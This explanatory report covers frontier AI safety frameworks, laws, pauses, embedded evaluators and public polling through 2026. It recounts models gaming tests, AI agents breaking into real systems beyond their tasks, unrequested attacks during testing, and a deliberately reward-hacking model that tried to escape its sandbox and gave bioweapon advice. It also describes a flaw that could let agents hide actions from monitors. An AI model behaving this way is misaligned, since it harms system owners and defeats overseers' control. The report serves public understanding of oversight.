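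That timing gives critics their best argument, because a pledge to stop matters only when a company is close to having to stop, and Anthropic gave up its pledge as that point approached. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, worried in TIME in February 2026 that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Critics can also object that every developer can make the collective action argument. If each continues because the others do, nobody stops, even if all would prefer to.

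Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. A single careless competitor near the frontier is therefore enough to free Anthropic from both promises. If there were four close competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four had them would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. Anthropic would also need evidence about companies that keep much of their work secret, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

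In the company's defence, the old pledge didn't require it to publish regular risk reports, and an unconditional promise that a company expects to break is worth little. In April 2026 the company also stated explicitly that it may pause for other reasons, and in November it postponed training its next model though no rule required it to. That decision shows a company can be more careful than its policy requires, but outsiders can't rely on voluntary caution as they can on a rule, because the same executives can reverse it.

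Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still defends the reasoning behind the change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants developers to slow down, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

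OpenAI added an exception based on competitors' behaviour before Anthropic did. In April 2025, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

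### How outsiders grade the frameworks

The most detailed grading of the frameworks is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from the practice of industries in which accidents kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and who is accountable. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%.

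Almost no company stated how much risk it would accept as a number. Aviation regulators do, with a target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The researchers also found that companies generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or search systematically for risks nobody had thought of. Even a guess at an acceptable level of risk would give others something specific to disagree with, whereas a promise to keep risks "acceptable" fits almost any decision. Any number for AI would be a guess, because aviation has a century of accident data and AI has no catastrophes to count.

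The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of outside experts grades companies. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The index covers more than the text of a framework, and the institute is an advocacy group, but its ranking is similar to SaferAI's from earlier in 2025, with Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of the other three.

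Both gradings predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1. Anthropic's new version probably deserves a lower score than the old one on the missing rules for pausing, but a higher score on published analysis and outside review.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, notably because it covers misaligned models that a company uses internally, but still "totally inadequate". Its main objection was that OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Two developers could both promise to "sufficiently minimise" a risk when one means a 1% chance of failure and the other means 30%.

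### What developers must do by law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, including the role outside evaluators played. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

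The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and that involves, for example, a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control. Developers must explain how they assess such risks, but they choose the tests and set the thresholds themselves. They don't need an outside audit or permission to release a model.

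SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep separate documents for legal purposes. Anthropic's compliance frameworks, which are separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, cover the definitions in laws such as SB 53. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit California's law and the European rules, while its Preparedness Framework also contains internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Companies may have good reasons to separate these documents, since a legal text needs precise definitions and a policy needs room for judgement. But the separation may make it harder for the state to hold a company to its more ambitious promises.

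New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, and it now centres on a framework that developers must publish. The law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, shorter than California's, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

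Illinois has gone further on independent review. Its SB 315 will require developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, whereas no law required METR's review of Anthropic. An annual audit could reveal that a company has not followed its own framework. But developers release several models a year, so a model could be on the market for months before an auditor examined the process that led to its release.

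Only the European Union directly requires developers to test. Its AI Act has rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

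A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply with the law. Developers that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions such as models similar to one that has already proved safe enough. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the law but can show its compliance in other ways. The Commission's power to withdraw a model comes close to the government veto that American pollsters have asked about, but it normally applies after release, and developers do not need approval to release a model.

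The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, creates no legal duties. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press reported that Trump described the accord as an agreement to "self-police". Its auditor provision is stronger on paper than anything in California's law, but a company that ignores it risks only embarrassment, whereas California can fine a company that breaks its published framework. Anthropic had already accepted embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, and Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommends similar steps.

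Amodei has asked Congress for more than any of these laws contains. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he proposes five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies must assess risks before they train new frontier models or use them internally, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.
- The government, or evaluators that it has approved, must test and audit models. Officials may block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
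- Companies must admit independent evaluators with access close to that of employees.
- Companies must wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
- Officials may stop training or deployment if a model's safety and security do not match its capabilities.

He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in many areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they obeyed the rules. Because he heads a frontier developer, his call for a power to block releases makes it harder for other companies to claim that such a power is unworkable. He also has an interest in rules that bind his competitors, and large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones.

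Anthropic's own waiting period will be 14 days, and the company may lengthen it later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Fourteen days is between a sixth and a quarter of the period Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

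## How did developers apply their safeguards in 2025 and 2026?

In 2025 and 2026, the leading developers withheld some dangerous abilities from the general public, delayed releases and stopped parts of their training. Most of this happened in 2026, much of it after their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The companies themselves decided when to hold back, and outsiders usually saw the evidence late or only in part.

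### Outside tests before release

In 2025, outside testing usually involved a developer giving a non-profit or government institute access to a nearly finished model shortly before launch. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of how long the model could work on its own, whether it schemed against its overseers, how well it could plan laboratory work and how good it was at cyberattacks. These supplemented OpenAI's own tests under its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic let CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, test its safeguards, and credited both bodies with materially improving its security.

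METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, and thought more testing effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

Tests just before launch also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research, which checks whether models deceive their developers, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A company's own staff may use a model for months before customers do, and a model with bad aims could do harm in that time. Safety also depends partly on whether the company's monitoring covers all its systems, which nobody can learn from the model alone. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better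 than usual.

METR tried a broader approach in early 2026 through a voluntary pilot. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR's researchers access to their most capable internal models so that METR could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

### Models that the public did not get, or got in part

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for the decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners in April 2026. METR's pilot, which ended on March 16, covered Anthropic's most capable internal models of the time, but it examined how agents behaved inside the company, not misuse by customers.

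Restricting access is the main safeguard in this arrangement, because some of the people with access use models without the usual filters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's general products block requests for malware and attack tools, while partners can use Mythos 5, a later model, without those blocks. Security teams need this to find vulnerabilities before attackers do, but a careless or dishonest partner would also have the model's full abilities.

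OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because the company wanted to sell it widely. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had, making Astra the first model the company had placed at that level. A model reaches the level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

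Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

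OpenAI decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra, and began the release in early September. It limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned a later programme for defenders. Astra refused 91.5% of test attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and separate filters check what gets past the model's refusals. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

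OpenAI also tested whether Astra would break rules on its own, by giving it very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But when the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, it carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on simulated targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, The Next Web reported in September. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

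OpenAI counted attempted attacks and the institute counted completed ones, so Astra's greater skill may explain some of the difference. It cannot explain all of it, because a model has to attempt an attack to complete one. Either the two set-ups gave the model different incentives to attack, or OpenAI's tests missed something. The institute reported its result on September 28, more than three weeks after the release began.

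On the same day, according to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is probably the most expensive release decision of the period, since Astra was a flagship product.

### When the safeguards failed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its testing of Mythos 5. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* reports that OpenAI agents also went beyond their tasks outside of tests,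 while collecting data on US federal government websites.

Anthropic's monitoring did not detect its incidents. The earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, which relied on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic started to go through its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its failure. The letter is hostile, but Anthropic largely concedes the point, saying it had generally reviewed only a sample of these records, after the fact. In a later post, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had also given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a task with no legitimate solution.

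A more ordinary failure involved the filters against biological weapons that Anthropic first released with its models in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors until April 2026. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, which limits the danger. But for eleven months, anyone who read Anthropic's policy would have believed that the filters covered more than they did. Outsiders know about the gap because Anthropic described it in its August Risk Report, which its 2026 policy requires it to publish.

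The same report rates the risk from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also disclosed a model more capable than Mythos 5 and had no plans to release it. A company can still use an unreleased model internally.

California sued OpenAI in November. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that claim.

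### The pauses

On August 18, OpenAI described its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause mainly stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This stage is risky because the model can run programs and use other tools while it practises. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) covers the end of OpenAI's second pause. Amodei announced the last of Anthropic's delays in a November 30 post. Freedom Bunker, a partisan blog, reproduces the post in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

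| Company, 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra might be "Critical" | reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | two weeks | resumed with stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | the same | its largest planned reinforcement learning run | until August 28 | restarted under new safety and security requirements |
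| Anthropic, August | the July incidents | outside cyber tests of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments | up to several weeks | mostly resumed by August 31, with some environments still awaiting review |
| OpenAI, late September | a research model gained limited internet access | training of its most capable models | less than two weeks | resumed on October 1 without internet access |
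| Anthropic, November | no incident, according to Amodei | start of training for its next model | at least six weeks | review due in January |

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research from these stops. Its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the company's chips are already fully busy, it can do about 17% less of that work, because what took 1 unit of computing now takes 1.2. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

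Outsiders could not fully check whether the work that resumed was safer. Before restarting on October 1, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, published the results of an earlier pilot review, which had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

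Anthropic had slowed some of its work before any incident came to light. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had learned to earn rewards without doing the tasks. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. Anthropic had commercial reasons for some of this, since the theft of a model would hurt the company as well as endanger others.

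Anthropic later tested whether the effort on training environments mattered by deliberately training a model on 80 flawed environments, where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its restricted environment and attack other systems, and it gave advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy the grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe in the same cybersecurity simulations. The test is good evidence that flawed training can produce dangerous behaviour, but weaker evidence that the April freeze was enough, because the July incidents involved models from the normal training process.

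### One company slowing down, or all of them

In its August post, Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the field, which needs rules that developers can verify one another are following. All the pauses in the table are examples of pacing within a company. While Anthropic delayed training its next model, Google continued to release models, including four in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and November 18.

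Even for the company that slows down, the effect may be small. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Their benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Suppose that the delay costs Anthropic six full weeks of progress in a year. Its pace would then be

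1.9 × 46/52 ≈ 1.7

times the old one. The real reduction is probably smaller, because Anthropic can improve existing models and methods while it waits.

Many people in the industry wanted developers to do more. By the end of August, many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for coordination on the speed of development. On September 12, Amodei argued in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", for slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, backed the idea. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and President Trump opposed it.

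Mark Zuckerberg also dissented. In mid-September, he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported that month. His example supports pacing within a company, which nobody in this dispute opposes, but it doesn't address the worry that a company that delays will fall behind one that doesn't.

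After Amodei asked Congress for a legal speed limit in his second essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would regulate it. Le Pogam also expected large companies to shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals.

### The evaluators whom the companies promised to admit

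Amodei's plan began with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to admitting. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The leaders of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft made supportive statements. Within a week, more than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such work credible. They asked companies to choose evaluators that have no other significant business with them and that keep full control of what they publish. They also asked that payment never depend on the findings and that evaluators disclose the access they received.

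By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both brought in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the start of its programme on October 15, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the conditions for each of OpenAI's four assessors.

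| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | six METR employees; SecureBio and Accenture in other roles | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Subject | risks, incidents and the company's practices | a separate, agreed question for each assessor |
| Access | roughly that of staff who assess risk | selected models, data and documents |
| Out of reach | customer data, legal advice, design of the models | internal chat messages; whatever the agreed scope leaves out |
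| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Apollo needs OpenAI's approval or involvement |
| Publishing | no veto; redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand | OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not for being unfavourable |

Anthropic's terms with METR come close to what it promised. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content. The terms fall short on model design, which Anthropic normally withholds because METR also works with Anthropic's competitors.

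OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators fall well short of what Altman said. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo stays for four months, and can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will examine a single large training run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

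Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, but that these assessors would hardly be able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that the field has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The harshest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, who said the structure lets the company hide whatever it wants. They have a grievance, but they also worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation and saw how OpenAI treats outsiders.

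That investigation shows why time and access matter. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that three outside researchers had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than a human researcher's.

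Full access does not guarantee that the public can check the conclusions. In METR's study of Anthropic's pace, which the two had arranged before the September pledge, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His second reason is serious, since publishing the evidence might worsen the risk METR was measuring. But developers could use the same reason to withhold almost anything they know about speeding up AI research.

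### How much cost the companies accept

Pauses after an incident are weak evidence that a company would protect the public at its own expense. A break-in by its own agents exposes a developer to lawsuits and frightens customers, so the developer has good business reasons to stop and repair its defences. The limits on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's freeze in April and its delay in November are better evidence, because no incident had forced the company to act. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is partly such a case, but it became public during the company's second pause, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing. In all four cases, the developer gave up revenue or time although no binding rule required it to.

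The companies have been less willing to give up control. OpenAI accepted two pauses within three months and a product that sometimes interrupts its users, but it would not give assessors its internal messages or free access to its staff. Anthropic gave METR wide access and the right to complain about redactions, but still decides what evidence the public sees on the speed of its research. Neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development.

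Competition also limits how long a company will hold back alone. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Two such delays would use up a three-month lead. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), citing the news agency AFP, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards during the delay. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress by January. An extension would set Anthropic back more than any of the pauses that developers had completed by then.

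## Do majorities want stricter safeguards than developers adopt?

A poll can be compared with a company's practice only if both concern the same thing. A poll on whether developers should publish test results, for example, doesn't measure opinion on who should run the tests. The table therefore divides safeguards into seven dimensions and compares a typical poll finding on each with what the leading developers were doing by late 2026. "Public stricter" means a majority chose something beyond the usual practice. "About the same" means the practice roughly meets what the majority asked for. "Not comparable" means pollsters have not asked about the choice developers face.

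| Dimension | What people say | What developers do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether models are tested | 71% for a bill requiring tests before release, 13% against (AI Policy Institute) | all the leading developers test, but no US law directly requires it | about the same, except that people want a legal duty |
| Who tests | 89% for independent review before deployment (Verasight) | mostly their own staff, plus outsiders they choose | public stricter |
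| What is published | 89% for publishing safety-test results (Verasight) | findings on major models, with redactions | about the same |
| Who can block a release | 80% for a federal power to block a risky system (Verasight) | the company's leadership decides | public stricter |
| What happens when a danger is found | nearly two thirds for a pause until safety is proven (Future of Life Institute) | extra safeguards, limited access, sometimes a cancelled release | not comparable |
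| How fast development goes | 55% call a slowdown good, 13% bad (Reuters/Ipsos) | delays of a few weeks at single companies | public stricter |
| Who gets access to dangerous abilities | 71% put keeping AI from enemies before developers' freedom, 17% the reverse (AI Policy Institute) | filters for the public, fuller access for vetted customers | not comparable |

### Testing and publication

Developers already run tests before release, so the disagreement about testing is mainly over whether they should be free to stop. Under California's law, a developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, but can replace it with one that commits it to fewer tests. A federal testing requirement would end developers' freedom to stop testing.

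Developers seem to test for the catastrophic risks that people have in mind. The AI Policy Institute described government tests of whether AI could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and the developers' frameworks cover much the same risks. But people may want broader tests. The Institute for Family Studies found majorities in favor of testing for eleven kinds of harm, including harm to mental health, and the frameworks don't cover most of them.

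The public's and developers' views on how demanding tests should be are harder to compare. The testing bill that 71% supported would include tests to ensure that AI systems "cannot be weaponized by bad actors", which no test can establish. In OpenAI's tests, about 1 in 12 attempts to trick GPT-6 Astra into giving forbidden cyber help got past the model's own refusals, though separate filters would have caught some. Read literally, the bill sets a standard that no developer meets, but most respondents probably did not read it so closely.

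Pollsters have also asked almost entirely about tests before public release. In these polls, they did not ask about the harm a model can do while a company's own staff are using it, which Apollo Research has pointed out, or about how hard testers try to bring out a model's full ability. These choices largely determine whether a test is any good, but these polls don't measure the gap between the public and developers on them, so there isn't enough evidence to call it narrow.

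Anthropic publishes risk reports and OpenAI publishes findings on major releases, which is roughly what 89% of Verasight's respondents wanted. The dispute is over what the companies redact. Someone who wants results published may accept a report that omits how to make a pathogen more infectious but object to one that omits how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Verasight did not ask about redactions, so the verdict "about the same" applies only to publishing results in some form.

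### Who checks, and who may refuse

The best evidence of a gap comes from questions that include an option resembling current practice, as several of the AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions from June 2026 do. Under the "company-led" option, AI companies would write their own safety standards, follow them, and judge whether they were meeting them. This fairly describes a safety framework, and the question began with the industry's best argument for it, that the companies understand the technology best. Under the "light-touch" option, the government would rely mostly on the companies' own tests and step in mainly after something had gone wrong.

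Questions about pace also include a status quo option. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, surveyed 6,594 people online in March 2026 and found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, 26% thought the pace was right, 2% thought it was too slow and 15% were unsure.

| Question | Closest to current practice | Stricter answer | Lead of the stricter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets safety standards and judges compliance? (AI Policy Institute) | companies, 24% | federal government, 62% | 38 points |
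| Should government review before release be compulsory? (AI Policy Institute) | no, voluntary, 22% | yes, 65% | 43 points |
| When should the government step in? (AI Policy Institute) | mainly after problems, 20% | formal review before release, 68% | 48 points |
| Who should test? (Americans for Responsible Innovation, Republican voters) | companies, voluntarily, 17% | independent testers, by law, 71% | 54 points |
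| How is the pace? (Blue Rose Research) | about right, 26% | too fast, 57% | 31 points |

The polls give only weak evidence that the gap is widest on who checks models and who may refuse a release. The stricter answer leads by more on checking than on pace, but "too fast" led by 37 points in AP-NORC's September poll, about the same as the 38-point lead for government-led standards. The polls also used different samples, and people who say "too fast" have not chosen a policy.

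The evidence on developers' practices supports the idea more strongly than the evidence on public opinion. Nearly nine in ten adults support a kind of independent review that exists in a weak form. Outsiders now examine some models before release, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have brought evaluators into their offices. About four in five adults support a federal veto, but no US official can require a developer to get permission before a release. Developers have also hardly moved towards letting outsiders block releases, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators that power.

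Half of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters, according to the AI Policy Institute.

### When a test finds a danger, and how fast to go on

Developers and the public say similar things about what should happen when a model turns out to be dangerous. Among Republican voters, 81% would let the government delay such a model until the developer had addressed the risks. In their frameworks, developers promise safeguards before release, and they have sometimes acted before they were sure of the danger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that three leading developers had recently applied enhanced safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models could help someone make biological weapons.

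OpenAI would say that it addressed the risks of GPT-6 Astra before selling it by blocking the advanced cyber functions for most users. A supporter of the Future of Life Institute's pause could reply that OpenAI had not proved Astra safe. Both would be right by their own standards, and no pollster has asked how much remaining risk should stop a release.

The public is stricter about the pace of AI development than developers are in practice. 55% of adults would welcome a slowdown, though some of them might be content with a modest one. By METR's measure, however, Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025, and a six-week delay leaves most of that acceleration in place. The public's view is closer to that of some developers' leaders, such as Amodei, who also says he wants a slower pace.

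### Who gets access to dangerous abilities

In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute polled 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. Support was 73% among Republicans and 59% among Democrats. Half of voters also thought the United States should use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and aggressive testing, while 23% wanted the United States to build one as fast as possible to outpace China.

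Two years later the AI Policy Institute found almost the same support for export controls on AI software and hardware, at 64% overall, 72% among Republicans and 61% among Democrats. The similarity is partly due to chance, because support for the same controls had been only 50% in January 2026.

The institute also asked which of two AI policy goals matters more. In June 2026, 71% chose keeping powerful AI out of the hands of America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, and 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public. In ten competitive congressional districts polled early in the year, 69% put keeping AI from enemies first, according to the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026). Because the first option combines two aims, someone who wants American companies to race ahead could choose it for the strategic advantage,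 so the 71% is a poor measure of support for restricting access.

None of these questions describes the choice that developers face. Anthropic had to decide whether to give a bank's security team a model that finds and exploits software flaws, and OpenAI had to decide how many legitimate requests its filters should block in order to stop the dangerous ones. People would probably want tight limits on help with bioweapons if a pollster described the danger. In a British survey for the consultancy Public First, Dupont (2023) asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely various AI risks were within thirty years and how dangerous they would be. Few respondents had heard of the concern about AI-designed bioweapons, but on average they rated it the most dangerous risk. They rated faked photos and videos the most likely.

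Open weights raise the hardest question about access. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can filter requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, it can't do any of this for the copies other people run, and users with some skill can train the model to stop refusing requests. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their flagship models private, whereas Meta published those of its Llama models.

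TIME reported that voters in the 2024 poll might be broadly sceptical of open-source AI, but gave no percentage. It described open release as publishing a model's "source code", which leaves out the weights, the part that matters most for misuse. Two other findings suggest that many people would oppose open release of the most capable models if they thought through the consequences. Publishing weights makes a model available to everyone, including China, and 63% wanted to make exporting models to China illegal. In addition, 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

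According to the AI Policy Institute, an "off switch" can mean that the government controls access to specialised chips, that the developer restricts or revokes access to a running model, or that someone cuts the power or network connection to a data centre. The institute's question did not specify which. Only chip controls and cutting the power or network connection would work on a model whose weights had been published, and cutting the power would work only if officials knew where every copy was running.

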